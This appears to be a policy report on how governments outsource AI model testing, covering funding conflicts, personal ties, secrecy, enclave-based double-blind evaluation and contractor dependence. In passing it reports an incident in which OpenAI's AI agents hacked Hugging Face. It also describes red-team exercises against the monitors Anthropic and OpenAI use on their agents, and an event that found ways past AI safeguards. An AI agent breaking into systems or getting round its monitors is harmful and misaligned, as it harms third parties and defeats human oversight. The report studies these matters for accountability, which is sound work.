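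Epoch relies on Coefficient Giving for most of its large donations. Coefficient Giving gave about $47.8 million, or 96%, of the $50.1 million in stated amounts on Epoch's list of donations of $70,000 or more. Nearly half of that came from a single grant of $22.7 million in October 2026. These figures exclude smaller donations, one grant without a published amount and Epoch's income from clients.

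Coefficient Giving has funded many of the organisations that governments have used, though there seems to be no complete count of the evaluators that depend on it. At least four of the British Taskforce's eleven partners in 2023 had received money from it or belonged to an organisation that had: RAND, Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and ARC Evals. The same is true of Rethink Priorities, which won Britain's largest evaluation contract, and of at least three of the six organisations in the EU's group on chemical and biological weapons. The grants may be a small part of some of these organisations' income.

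Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that all but a few members of the AI Evaluator Forum belong to a network that grew on money from effective altruism. People also move between donors and evaluators. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, previously led Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety programme, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*.

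A donor of this kind is more likely to influence which tests exist than their results, because it has no obvious wish for a model to pass. If one foundation cares most about catastrophic risks, the organisations it supports will become good at measuring those risks, and a government that buys what is available may neglect fraud or discrimination. Two evaluators with the same donor may also share assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Epoch says it looks for full editorial independence over anything it publishes, whoever pays. That protects a study's conclusions, but a donor can still influence which subjects are studied.

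Concern about this influence reached Congress in December 2023, when leaders of the House science committee from both parties wrote to NIST about its plans to fund outside research for the new AI Safety Institute. The press reported that RAND was expected to receive the funding. The members complained that NIST had not announced a competition, and wrote that findings in AI safety research were often self-referential and had not faced enough expert criticism. Politico had reported that Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than $15 million that year. NIST replied that it was exploring a competitive process and had made no decision.

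The letter was mainly about research quality and the lack of a competition. An open competition would have let other researchers apply, but a group with one dominant donor could still have won. RAND also complicates the proposal to use federally funded research centres as neutral assessors, because it runs several of these centres under strict conflict-of-interest rules while other parts of the organisation accept private grants.

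METR has avoided dependence on a single donor. Its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced funding from a group that includes the Gates Foundation, MacKenzie Scott and the Skoll Foundation. Its donors now also include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and Britain's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the EU AI Office on the risk of losing control of AI systems. METR does not list Coefficient Giving as a supporter, but its list is incomplete.

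An organisation with many donors can still receive money from people with a stake in the AI industry. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends grants to both METR and Epoch, and most of its money comes from Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. A ban on gifts from developers' employees does not cover gifts from the developers' investors.

### Personal ties

In September 2026 critics turned to METR's personal connections. METR and Redwood Research had investigated an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Curi reported that a lead investigator was married to Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and that an Anthropic employee had just left to work at METR. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. METR also repeated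 that it took no funding from the leading laboratories.

Both replies are relevant, but neither settles the question. The people involved could have discussed an appointment before the date it took effect, and a ban on company money does not cover a household's income or friendships. The strongest evidence about these ties is METR's own disclosure, quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), that some staff had "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shared a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from evaluating Anthropic if the independence rules for accountants applied to its staff.

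AI companies and safety officials, however, told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the laboratories are well suited to judge what models can do. METR's history supports the second point. Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 after three years, partly because she thought a neutral organisation should develop evaluations, according to TIME. She might not have known how to build one without that experience.

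METR has also published criticism of the companies it knows best. METR's *Updates* describes two exercises in 2026 in which a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities, and a Redwood Research employee took part in the second. This counts against the idea that friendships keep METR silent, but readers cannot know whether a less friendly tester would have found more problems or described the same ones more harshly.

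Government staff have similar connections. Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded the organisation from which METR later split off, and became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. He later joined the OpenAI foundation's board. The US institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, went to Anthropic in 2025. Jade Leung, chief technology officer of Britain's institute, came from OpenAI. Rishi Sunak, who created the British institute as prime minister, became an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in 2025 and said he would give his pay to charity.

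A government therefore cannot avoid personal ties by doing the testing itself. But it can impose rules, such as bans on holding shares and waiting periods before a new job, more easily on its own employees than on a contractor's staff, who are bound only by their employer's rules or the contract. British ministers and senior officials, for example, must seek advice before taking certain outside jobs when they leave.

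### An experiment with pollution auditors

An experiment in India directly tested a change in auditors' incentives, whereas most arguments about those incentives rest on scandals or theory. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with Gujarat's environmental regulator for two years. The state required certain industrial plants to hire an approved private firm to audit them every year. Each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee, which was often too low to cover a proper audit.

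The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. The 240 in the control group kept the existing system. The other 233 had a new one, with these features:

- **Random assignment:** The plant no longer chose its auditor.
- **Central payment:** A common fund paid auditors a fixed fee, high enough to do the job properly.
- **Re-checks:** Independent engineers measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings again.
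- **Pay for accuracy:** In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the re-checks.

Under the old system, auditors often reported false readings. In the control group, they reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, which are fine particles in smoke, but the researchers' own teams found that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit, so the auditors apparently knew what their clients needed.

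Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied with the limit. Firms that worked for plants in both groups reported more honestly under the new rules. The incentives therefore mattered more than whether an auditor was honest by nature.

Plants in the new system also reduced their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much pollution normally varies between plants). The average effect was modest. The worst polluters made the largest cuts, probably because they expected an honest report to bring penalties from the regulator.

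The experiment is good evidence that auditors respond to who selects and pays them, and that companies respond to honest audits. It is weaker evidence for any single reform. It introduced random assignment, central payment and re-checks together, so a government that copied only central payment could not expect the same result.

### What would carry over to AI

AI evaluators who want repeat business from a developer face much the same pressure as the auditors in Gujarat. The fee also matters in both cases, since a tester paid a low fixed price saves money by making fewer attempts. But AI tests have no equivalent of a chimney reading. Two honest teams can get different scores because one gave the model better tools or more time, so a different score on a re-check doesn't prove that someone cheated.

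Some checks are cheap to repeat because they run in software. Suppose a contractor gives a model 100 hacking tasks and ten attempts at each, for a total of 1,000 attempts. Britain's institute reported a cost of roughly $10 per attempt for its high-budget tests. At that rate, repeating a random fifth of the attempts would cost about $2,000 in computing. The government would also need the same version of the model, and staff to run the tests.

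A second team that repeated the test with the same settings would catch invented results but not a lack of effort, because it would copy the first team's limits. To catch a lack of effort, it would have to choose its own prompts and tools and spend more on some of the tasks. Expert red-teaming is harder to check this way, because much of the skill is deciding what to try next. A reviewer could still read the records and judge whether the testers had given up too early.

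The Gujarat regulator could also force a plant to accept an auditor and could punish one that polluted too much. The EU AI Office now has similar powers, but an American developer that dislikes its assigned auditor can refuse the audit.

### Disclosure

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. In the case of FrontierMath, anyone who knew in December 2024 that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the solutions could have treated the o3 score with more caution. Governments could ask suppliers to list any developers among their clients, owners and donors, and the share of income that comes from each. DSIT's contract notices name the supplier but not its other clients. Transluce's disclosure is the best example among these organisations because it gives percentages, which show how large a conflict is.

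However, readers do not always use such information well. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) describes an experiment in which people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this, they gave even more inflated advice, and the people they advised did not discount it enough. Officials with testing experience might do better, since they can check the work as well as the declaration.

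### Exclusion rules

Barring organisations with conflicts of interest removes the conflicts rather than just disclosing them, but the field is so small that strict rules could exclude most of the expertise. The AI Evaluator Forum would bar evaluators that leading developers own or govern, evaluators that do other significant business with them, and payments that depend on the findings. Scale would be barred for its training-data business even if Meta had no stake in it, and Faculty would probably be barred for reselling OpenAI models. Apollo could still charge for an evaluation because the rule only covers business other than evaluations.

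These conditions leave gaps, and so does the forum's longer standard, AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that the standard's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard requires an evaluator to disclose ownership by a competitor of the company under test, but does not expressly ban such a competitor from controlling the evaluator. This matters for a company like Scale, whose part-owner competes with most of the developers Scale might test. The standard also lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

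Some of these gaps would be easy to close. A government could require testers to declare job offers and bar them from joining the company they tested for a year after the test. Banning everyone who had ever worked at a developer would be a mistake, since it would exclude METR's founder and several senior public officials. Apollo's practice of removing people from particular evaluations is more proportionate, if the organisation has enough other staff to do the work.

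If a supplier works for an AI developer, the government should usually not let it test that developer or its competitors. Faculty, for example, could lose from a harsh report on OpenAI and gain from one on a rival. Faculty might still write a general guide to attacks on safeguards, because such a guide does not rank companies.

American procurement rules have long required agencies to identify and deal with this kind of organisational conflict before they award a contract. They don't apply in the same way to a CRADA, the unpaid research agreement that NIST used with Scale, because it is not a procurement contract. An agency can write equivalent conditions into the agreement, including a right to end the work if a developer buys part of its partner after the agency has checked the partner for conflicts.

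### Random assignment and a common pool

Random assignment requires several qualified organisations. That is realistic for running standard benchmarks or checking a company's procedures, but less so for specialised biology tests. A government should exclude organisations with conflicts of interest before choosing at random, but this may leave none to choose from.

Paying evaluators from a common pool breaks their financial link to the developers they test, even if the evaluators are not interchangeable. Developers could fund the pool through a compulsory levy, or through the voluntary fees that the Federation of American Scientists proposes for its clearinghouse. The pool would also need to pay for access to the models. If METR had to rely on free access from the developer it was testing, independent funding for salaries would remove only part of its dependence on that developer.

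Such a public pool would have to be large to replace donors. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, about seven times the American testing centre's annual allocation of $10 million, though the commitments may cover several years. Whoever ran a fund that large would have much the same influence over the choice of subjects as Coefficient Giving has now. Splitting the money among several independent committees would reduce that influence but add administrative costs.

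None of these payment schemes would force a developer to give testers access. After the Hugging Face incident, two experts quoted by Common Dreams said that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined it had done so with OpenAI's consent. They wanted a federal body that could compel documents and testimony, and could work with outside specialists such as METR. An investigator backed by that power would have less reason to worry that a critical report would end its access.

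## What outside organisations may see and publish

A tester with guaranteed access to a model may still be barred from seeing some of the information it needs or from disclosing its findings. AI testing involves three kinds of secret, each with a different owner.

| Secret | Who controls it | What stops an outside organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Classified knowledge of weapons and attacks | The state | Staff need security clearances and approved premises |
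| Developers' trade secrets and unreleased models | The developer | The developer can refuse access or demand silence, unless a law overrides it |
| Test questions | The government or contractor that wrote them | Running the test on the developer's servers can reveal the questions |

A public institute can hold all three if developers cooperate, but few contractors can. Secrecy therefore leaves officials with fewer suppliers to choose from, even before they consider price or skill.

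### Clearances and classified testing

In the United States, a company that handles classified material on its own premises needs a clearance for itself as well as for its staff. A government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor the company. Normally only US citizens can hold a personal clearance, which excludes many researchers at AI laboratories and nonprofits.

Nuclear weapons are the extreme case, because American law treats information about their design as classified even when a private person works it out independently. A nonprofit therefore can't just hire physicists to write a hard test. Officials can sometimes get round this by sharing a less sensitive version of what they know. In 2025 the National Nuclear Security Administration gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that the company's staff were allowed to see, and Anthropic used it to build a filter for dangerous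 nuclear conversations.

Biology needs much less secrecy because, as Thurnherr and colleagues point out, much of the testing concerns ordinary laboratory skills. SecureBio and its partners needed no classified material to build the Virology Capabilities Test. Its questions concern practical problems, and expert virologists averaged only about 22% on those in their own specialities.

American policy has moved towards classified testing of AI models' hacking abilities. The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026) lets officials share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". Breaking Defense (2026) reported that Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute think tank, complained that a developer could neither see nor contest the benchmark that decides its model's status.

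The deputy director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes that decision, said in August that the agency wanted "access to all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) points out that access could mean using a model through the company's own service, installing it on government systems or testing it for security. The deputy director, Tim Kosiba, did not disclose whether any developer had given the agency an unreleased model.

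Which agency leads the testing also affects outside organisations. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over this in May. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, works with outside evaluators such as Scale AI, and fewer of them will be able to take part if more of the work moves to the NSA. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that five Democratic senators asked the administration in August whether independent experts would have any role.

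### What developers show their testers

The US centre's agreements of May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI give government testers unusually good access. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre can evaluate models before and after release. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, because testers learn little about what a model could do if it refuses to answer. Experts from other agencies can join the evaluations, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models.

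The announcement mentions evaluators "from across government" but no contractors. A developer that gives a public body access to a model with its safeguards removed has not necessarily agreed to let that body's contractors use it. Officials who want outside help may need the developer's permission each time, or may have to limit the contractor to writing tests.

Britain's institute can also share access with other government bodies. In April 2026, the NSA's British counterparts said they could use Anthropic's restricted Mythos model through the institute, according to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). In 2025, the British and American testers each evaluated several versions of Anthropic's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

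Outside evaluators have sometimes received comparable access, but usually for a narrower purpose and on the developer's terms. Before releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI let METR read the model's written reasoning and confirmed a list of points about the model and its training. In return, METR needed approval from OpenAI's legal and communications teams before publishing its report. Later that year, Anthropic let METR review a fuller version of its sabotage risk report than the public one. In 2026, METR staff attacked the internal systems that both companies use to monitor their agents.

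Private testers sometimes learn more about a model than public ones do. METR received some information about GPT-5's training, while Britain's institute gets none about how companies train their leading models. But METR had to give the developer a veto over its report, and a report subject to such a veto would be a poor basis for advising a government about that developer.

Ties to a rival developer, such as Meta's stake in Scale AI, can also limit a tester's access. A contract can require separate staff for each client and ban them from sharing files, but it can't stop engineers from remembering how a rival's safeguards work.

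### The European rules

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission obtain access to AI models, including their source code, and appoint experts to evaluate them on its behalf. These experts must have relevant expertise, be independent of every AI provider, and be able to work carefully and objectively. Some may come from the Act's scientific panel, a group of specialists that advises the EU AI Office.

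Article 78 requires officials and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential information they learn. Authorities may ask only for strictly necessary data and must delete it once they no longer need it. These rules remove one argument against outsourcing, because a contractor has a legal duty of confidentiality as well as a contractual one.

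The Act's independence rule could be harder to meet. The European Commission hired its contractors to provide technical assistance, which may not count as appointing them to carry out an evaluation, so the rule may not apply if a contractor builds a test and officials run it. But if the Commission asked SecureBio to carry out the evaluation, it would have to consider that SecureBio also does evaluations for Anthropic.

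The tender makes the contractors' new tests "private to the Commission", so their staff must keep the questions secret. Other scientists therefore can't check whether the questions are good, and the Office needs its own experts to check them.

Enforcement may expose secret test questions. The Act gives developers procedural rights, and a company that faces a corrective measure will want to know which test it failed. If the Office has to reveal some of the questions to defend its decision, it can't safely use them again. A large reserve of unused questions would help, but it would be hard to build on the contractors' modest budgets.

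The EU also depends on its member states for classified work. It has no intelligence service like the NSA, and national authorities vet people for access to EU classified information. An EU contractor working on chemical and biological weapons may therefore know less about actual threats than a cleared government scientist in Paris or Berlin.

### How test questions leak

Benchmark data leaks often enough to matter. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 31 models that found strong evidence of leaks in about half of them. Another study it cites found that contamination inflated larger models' scores more.

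An evaluator can avoid leaks with an open-weight model by running the test on its own computers. With a closed model, the evaluator normally has to send its questions to the developer's servers. The developer can promise not to record them, but the evaluator must trust the promise and the engineers who carry it out. *FrontierMath*, whose problems OpenAI owned, showed that outsiders may know little about such arrangements.

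The developer could give the evaluator the model's weights, but then it would have to trust the evaluator with its most valuable property. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received the unencrypted weights of a leading model to protect a benchmark. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) concludes that existing methods protect evaluators' secrets especially poorly.

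Governments have the same problem with their own tests. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes the exclusive data on NIST's evaluation platform. Those data stay secret only if the developer can't read them while its model is answering.

### Testing a model without showing the questions

OpenMined, the nonprofit that signed a research agreement with the US centre in March 2026, is working on a way to protect both sides' secrets. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) gives three reasons a model, dataset or benchmark might have to stay confidential: intellectual property, data protection and national security. The partners plan to use PySyft, OpenMined's free software.

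The method relies on a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer. Its chips encrypt whatever is in memory, so the company that owns the machine can't read it. The enclave can also produce a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. If anyone changes the software, the fingerprint changes too. Trask and colleagues describe a test in seven steps:

1. The developer prepares its model and the code that runs it. The evaluator prepares its questions and scoring code.
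2. One of them rents a machine with an enclave and starts it. That party can switch the machine off but has no other special powers.
3. Each side requests the signed fingerprint and checks that the enclave is running the software they agreed on.
4. If necessary, each side supplies a dummy version of its model or questions, so that the other can write code that will work with the real ones.
5. Both upload their real material through encrypted connections.
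6. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may black out sensitive parts, as long as the software confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions, which cannot send data out.
7. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever side they have chosen, or to both.

Britain's institute and Anthropic tried an early version with OpenMined in 2024, using the old public model GPT-2 and five rows from a public biology dataset in place of their secrets. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. Computation took only 71 seconds of that. The trial showed that two organisations could follow the procedure, but it didn't test whether the procedure would protect real secrets.

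The first test to involve real secrets took place in August 2026. AVERI, the auditing nonprofit, tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unused questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark owned by the industry consortium MLCommons. The questions covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute then tested the same model with its own private questions about harmful content. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Google could not see the questions or the answers, and that the testers could not see the model's weights.

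However, the testers still had to trust Google more than the method ideally requires. An enclave is supposed to protect its users unless the cloud company and the chip manufacturer work together against them. Here Google was both the cloud company and the model's owner. Its services signed and checked the fingerprint, and some of its code was too hard to convert into a form that others could inspect. AVERI knowingly accepted this. A government with a valuable secret test might want a different company to run the machine.

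The model was also a small one from 2025 that ran on a single graphics chip. The largest models need many machines, and the timing of messages between those machines could reveal information about the model. Enclaves slow the computation by less than 5%, so the main burden is the time people spend on legal agreements and code review.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes the method as particularly useful for cybersecurity tests and government bodies. It works best with a fixed set of questions. Expert red-teaming is harder to fit into a procedure where both sides approve the code beforehand, because it is partly improvised. If the questions are classified, the people who write them and the system that runs them still need official approval, even when an enclave is used.

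NIST reported no results when it announced its work with OpenMined, so the evidence for the method comes from pilots outside the American agreement. If the method works with larger models, a contractor could run a government's private test without the developer learning the questions, and the developer would have less reason to refuse.

### What the public gets to see

Government contracts may limit what a contractor can say publicly. Standard British government terms prevent suppliers from publicising a contract without approval. In the United States, the usual data clause lets contractors publish much of what they produce, but a long-standing alternative for specially commissioned work requires the contracting officer's written permission. An agency that chooses the stricter clause can withhold results that are embarrassing as well as those that are dangerous.

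Governments have published some joint work without giving attackers the details. DualChem's results are public, and CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes the findings of a competition in which people attacked AI agents. CAISI ran the competition with Britain's institute and the security company Gray Swan.

Sometimes the public gets only part of the result. When Britain's institute published its first test results in May 2024, it replaced the names of the five models with colours. Readers could learn roughly what such models could do but not which company's safeguards were weakest. The US centre halted its own reports in June 2026, but not completely, since NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released a week after the press reported the halt. A policy that allows reports on Chinese models but not American ones is hard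 to justify on security grounds alone.

NIST never published the results of one large outsourced exercise. In October 2024, NIST and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran a two-day event at a conference in Virginia, where about 40 researchers attacked AI systems and found 139 new ways to get past the systems' safeguards. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* blames politics for the decision not to publish. A participant confirmed in *unofficial publication* (2025) that the group wrote a report that never came out. The participant hinted that the change of administration in January 2025 was the reason, but gave no direct evidence.

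| Work | Outside partner | What the public received |
|---|---|---|
| DualChem | Scale AI | Results |
| Competition to attack AI agents | Gray Swan | Findings |
| Hacking tests with higher limits | Irregular | Results, but not the private tasks |
| EU tests for serious risks | FAR.AI's consortium and others | New tests stay private to the Commission |
| NIST's 2024 red-teaming event | Humane Intelligence | No official report |

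Withholding a report has drawbacks even when there is good reason to do it. Developers who did not take part can't fix the weaknesses it describes, and other researchers can't find mistakes in the method. Campus Technology notes that under the classified American framework, customers won't know which tests a model underwent, what counted as a pass or how it compared with its competitors.

The senators who wrote in August asked for an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary. Governments could require the same format in their testing contracts. The contractor would deliver a public summary with the method, the main scores and the limits of the test, and officials would keep the questions and any working attacks in the annex.

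## What is lost when an outside partner changes course

A government's copy of a contractor's test questions is useful only if officials can still use them after the contractor leaves. A partner may leave because its contract expires, its senior staff start a company, its owner loses interest or, as with Scale AI, a developer buys nearly half the business. The damage depends mostly on what the partner kept for itself and how long a replacement would need to learn the job.

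### How dependence forms

Suppose a ministry hires a laboratory to build a private test of AI models' hacking skill. The laboratory writes the tasks, sets up simulated computers for the models to attack, and adjusts the prompts and tools until the models perform at their best. Its staff also learn which tasks are faulty and how much scores vary between runs of the same model. After a year, the ministry may have a report and a spreadsheet, while the laboratory has the working software, the people who can run it and a lot of knowledge that nobody wrote down.

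Several firms may compete for the first contract, but the winner gains experience that the others lack, so the buyer faces something close to a monopoly at renewal. The economist Oliver Williamson called this change the "fundamental transformation".

This advantage lets the existing supplier charge more than a rival, by roughly the rival's set-up cost spread over the length of the contract. Suppose a rival would run the hacking test for £300,000 a year, but would first need £150,000 to rebuild the simulated computers and learn the system. On a one-year contract, the existing supplier could charge almost £450,000 and still be cheaper. On a three-year contract, the rival could spread the set-up cost, so the existing supplier could charge only about £350,000 a year.

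Monitoring's value comes from repeating the same measurement, which a change of tester also makes harder. A new tester with better tools may get higher scores from the same model, which would look like progress in AI. To separate the effect of better tools from actual progress, the new tester has to rerun the test on older models. Developers regularly retire old models, so after a year or two this may no longer be possible.

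### "Only one supplier"

In Britain's early contract notices, officials repeatedly stated that only one firm could do the work, which looks like an admission of dependence. The regulations then in force allowed a direct award on technical grounds only if there was no reasonable alternative and the buyer hadn't ruled out alternatives by defining the job too narrowly.

The notices give little reason to think that officials had established this. DSIT's *Cyber, Safeguarding and Advisory Work* (2024), the notice for the Pattern Labs contract, gives the same explanation as the Trail of Bits notice, word for word except for the supplier's name. Both contracts were for cyber evaluations, and they were less than five months apart. The firms may have had different specialities, but neither notice describes them.

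Both forms also classify the purchase as outside the procurement regulations, yet cite one of those regulations as the reason for skipping a competition. In the later notice for SaferAI's review, DSIT entered "Justification" as the title, gave price and quality a weight of 100 each, and listed a lowest and a highest offer although it had received only one bid.

These look like stock wording and hurried form-filling. Officials were short of time in 2023, but they had a reason to prefer the technical ground to the exemption for extreme urgency. That exemption covered only events the buyer could not have foreseen, and the government had called the AI Safety Summit itself.

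So the notices are weak evidence that only one firm could do each job, and better evidence that officials didn't look for others. Not looking can still create dependence, because a department that never invites bids doesn't learn who else is capable. Britain's dependence doesn't seem to have lasted, since the AI Security Institute moved between suppliers for its hacking tests and later ran many tests itself.

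### The catalogue of software vulnerabilities

The closest precedent for losing a monitoring partner comes from computer security. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly reported flaw in software or hardware its own number, so that the people fixing it know they are discussing the same one. The nonprofit MITRE has run the catalogue since 1999, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) pays for it.

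On 15 April 2025, MITRE vice president Yosry Barsoum warned the programme's board that the contract would expire the next day. KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025) put the previous year's award at about $40 million. MITRE planned to keep the existing entries online but stop adding flaws after 16 April, so the catalogue would have started going out of date at once. Barsoum expected damage to national databases, security products, responses to attacks and critical infrastructure.

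Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025) reported that CISA extended the contract late that night by exercising an existing option. The extension was for 11 months, according to The Stack's *CVE board member launches new CVE Foundation after MITRE crisis*.

Accounts of the cause differ. MITRE's statement on 16 April referred to "incremental funding". In *Statement from Matt Hartman on the CVE Program*, Hartman denied on CISA's behalf that there had been a funding problem and blamed "a contract administration issue", which the agency resolved before any lapse. If he is right, a paperwork delay nearly stopped a funded service that CISA considered a priority. People close to the programme told KrebsOnSecurity that its budget had previously been left until the last minute.

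Within a day, members of the programme's board had announced a nonprofit, the CVE Foundation, to continue the work without relying on one government. Luxembourg's computer emergency centre launched a decentralised numbering system, and the EU's cybersecurity agency has since launched its own. VulnCheck, a security company, reserved blocks of CVE numbers in case the supply stopped. These alternatives make a total shutdown less likely, but they could weaken the catalogue, whose main value is that everyone uses the same numbers. Several competing systems would bring back the confusion it was meant to prevent.

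### Where the catalogue stands now

CISA and MITRE have since renegotiated the contract. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reported in March, citing unnamed sources, that the CVE programme had apparently moved from discretionary spending to a protected line in CISA's budget. Pete Allor, a board member who co-founded the CVE Foundation, said the programme had previously competed for leftover money. With funding more secure, the foundation began to reconsider its plans.

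Outsiders still can't check how secure the arrangement is. Minutes of the CVE Board (2026) for 21 January record an assurance that there was no funding cliff in March. They also show that a member asked again to see MITRE's contract, which the programme's secretariat could not provide. A freedom of information request for the contract was still unanswered by March, according to CSO Online. The board mostly gives advice, and MITRE has the final say over operations.

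After the near-lapse, two senior House Democrats, Thompson and Lofgren (2025), asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending, to study the programme. DiMolfetta (2026) reported that lawmakers planned to give the programme a basis in law through an amendment to the annual defence bill. According to the security company runZero, the amendment would make the government the programme's operator, a role that MITRE in effect has now, and create a formal governing board.

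CISA officials were wary of the details, warning in August that rigid rules could make it harder for the programme to adapt (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*). A law protects a programme from neglect more than from bad management, and it can lock in practices that soon need to change.

The CVE programme's workload is growing fast, partly because AI helps researchers find flaws. The programme had published more than 67,000 entries in 2026 by mid-September, and *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) gives a forecast of 96,000 for the whole year. In September, CISA promised to sustain the programme and published a plan to improve the quality of its records. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) quotes specialists who supported the aims but doubted the plan. One complained that it would not fix the growing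 share of new entries that lacked a machine-readable name for the affected software. Some experts have also asked whether CISA's budget cuts mean another organisation should take over from it.

An AI testing contract might not be rescued as quickly. The vulnerability catalogue has users worldwide, who protested within hours. If a private evaluation contract expired, only a handful of officials would notice, and they might have no reason to publicise it. The gap might become obvious only when a developer released a new model and nobody was ready to test it.

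### What happened when a contract did lapse

NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database, which takes each new entry in the CVE list of known software flaws and adds details such as a severity score and the affected products. A contractor employs the analysts who add these details. In February 2024 the contract lapsed, and the work almost stopped.

NIST awarded a new contract in May and promised to clear the backlog by the end of September. But the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) found that NIST had no plan for doing so. The backlog was about 13,000 entries in early June. To meet the deadline, analysts would have had to process about 6,200 a month, but they never processed more than 5,000. The backlog passed 27,000 by the end of 2025.

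During the contract lapse, NIST still had the database, the software and the name, but it lacked trained analysts. By its own account, it did not have a full team until November 2024, so a three-month gap between contracts reduced its capacity for about nine months. The lapse explains only part of the backlog, because the growing number of new flaws and NIST's poor planning also made it worse.

The lapse was also avoidable. According to Help Net Security's *How NIST fumbled management of the National Vulnerability Database*, the inspector general found that NIST had known for two years that it would need a new contractor. CISA had stopped contributing money in 2024, and the division in charge of the database was slow to ask for a replacement. A government that doesn't track when its contracts need renewing will have trouble with even a reliable outside partner.

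### Papers with Code

Governments also depend on outside bodies they have no agreement with, such as the owners of free data. Papers with Code, a website that Facebook (now Meta) bought in 2019, linked machine-learning papers to their software and ranked models by benchmark score. Researchers used it to find the best method for a task, and Stanford's AI Index drew on it for charts of technical progress. Officials who read the Index therefore relied, probably without knowing it, on a site that an AI developer owned and could close.

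Meta closed Papers with Code in July 2025. The site's address now leads to a page of popular papers on Hugging Face, and its ranking tables are gone, according to Codesota's *Papers with Code* (2026). Codesota presents itself as the site's successor, so it has an interest in making the loss sound large.

The site's data remain public, and it published them under a licence that allows reuse, according to Coursera, the online education company. Coursera cites one of the site's creators, who counted more than 18,000 papers and 1,500 ranking tables, probably in the site's early years. Anyone can still use the data to study progress up to mid-2025, but users lost the continuing work of finding new papers, matching them to benchmarks and correcting errors.

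Hugging Face may restore some of what was lost. *Reviving Papers with Code*, by its engineer nielz_r, describes using AI agents to read papers in bulk and generate ranking tables. This takes much less work than when volunteers entered scores by hand, but scores copied from different papers are not always comparable. A government that wants a continuous series would have to check that the new tables follow the old rules, or rebuild the tables itself.

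### The researchers who left Epoch AI

An organisation can also survive but lose important people. In April 2025, three Epoch AI researchers, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, announced a company called Mechanize, which aimed to fully automate work. It builds simulated workplaces where AI systems can practise tasks, and sells them to developers for training models.

Epoch's figures on computing power and training costs had many users, including the AI Index and the *International AI Safety Report*, and Britain's science department was a client around that time. None of these users lost access to anything. Epoch kept its name, its director and its datasets, which others may reuse freely. But it lost experienced forecasters who had written some of its best-known work and knew the reasons behind many of its estimates.

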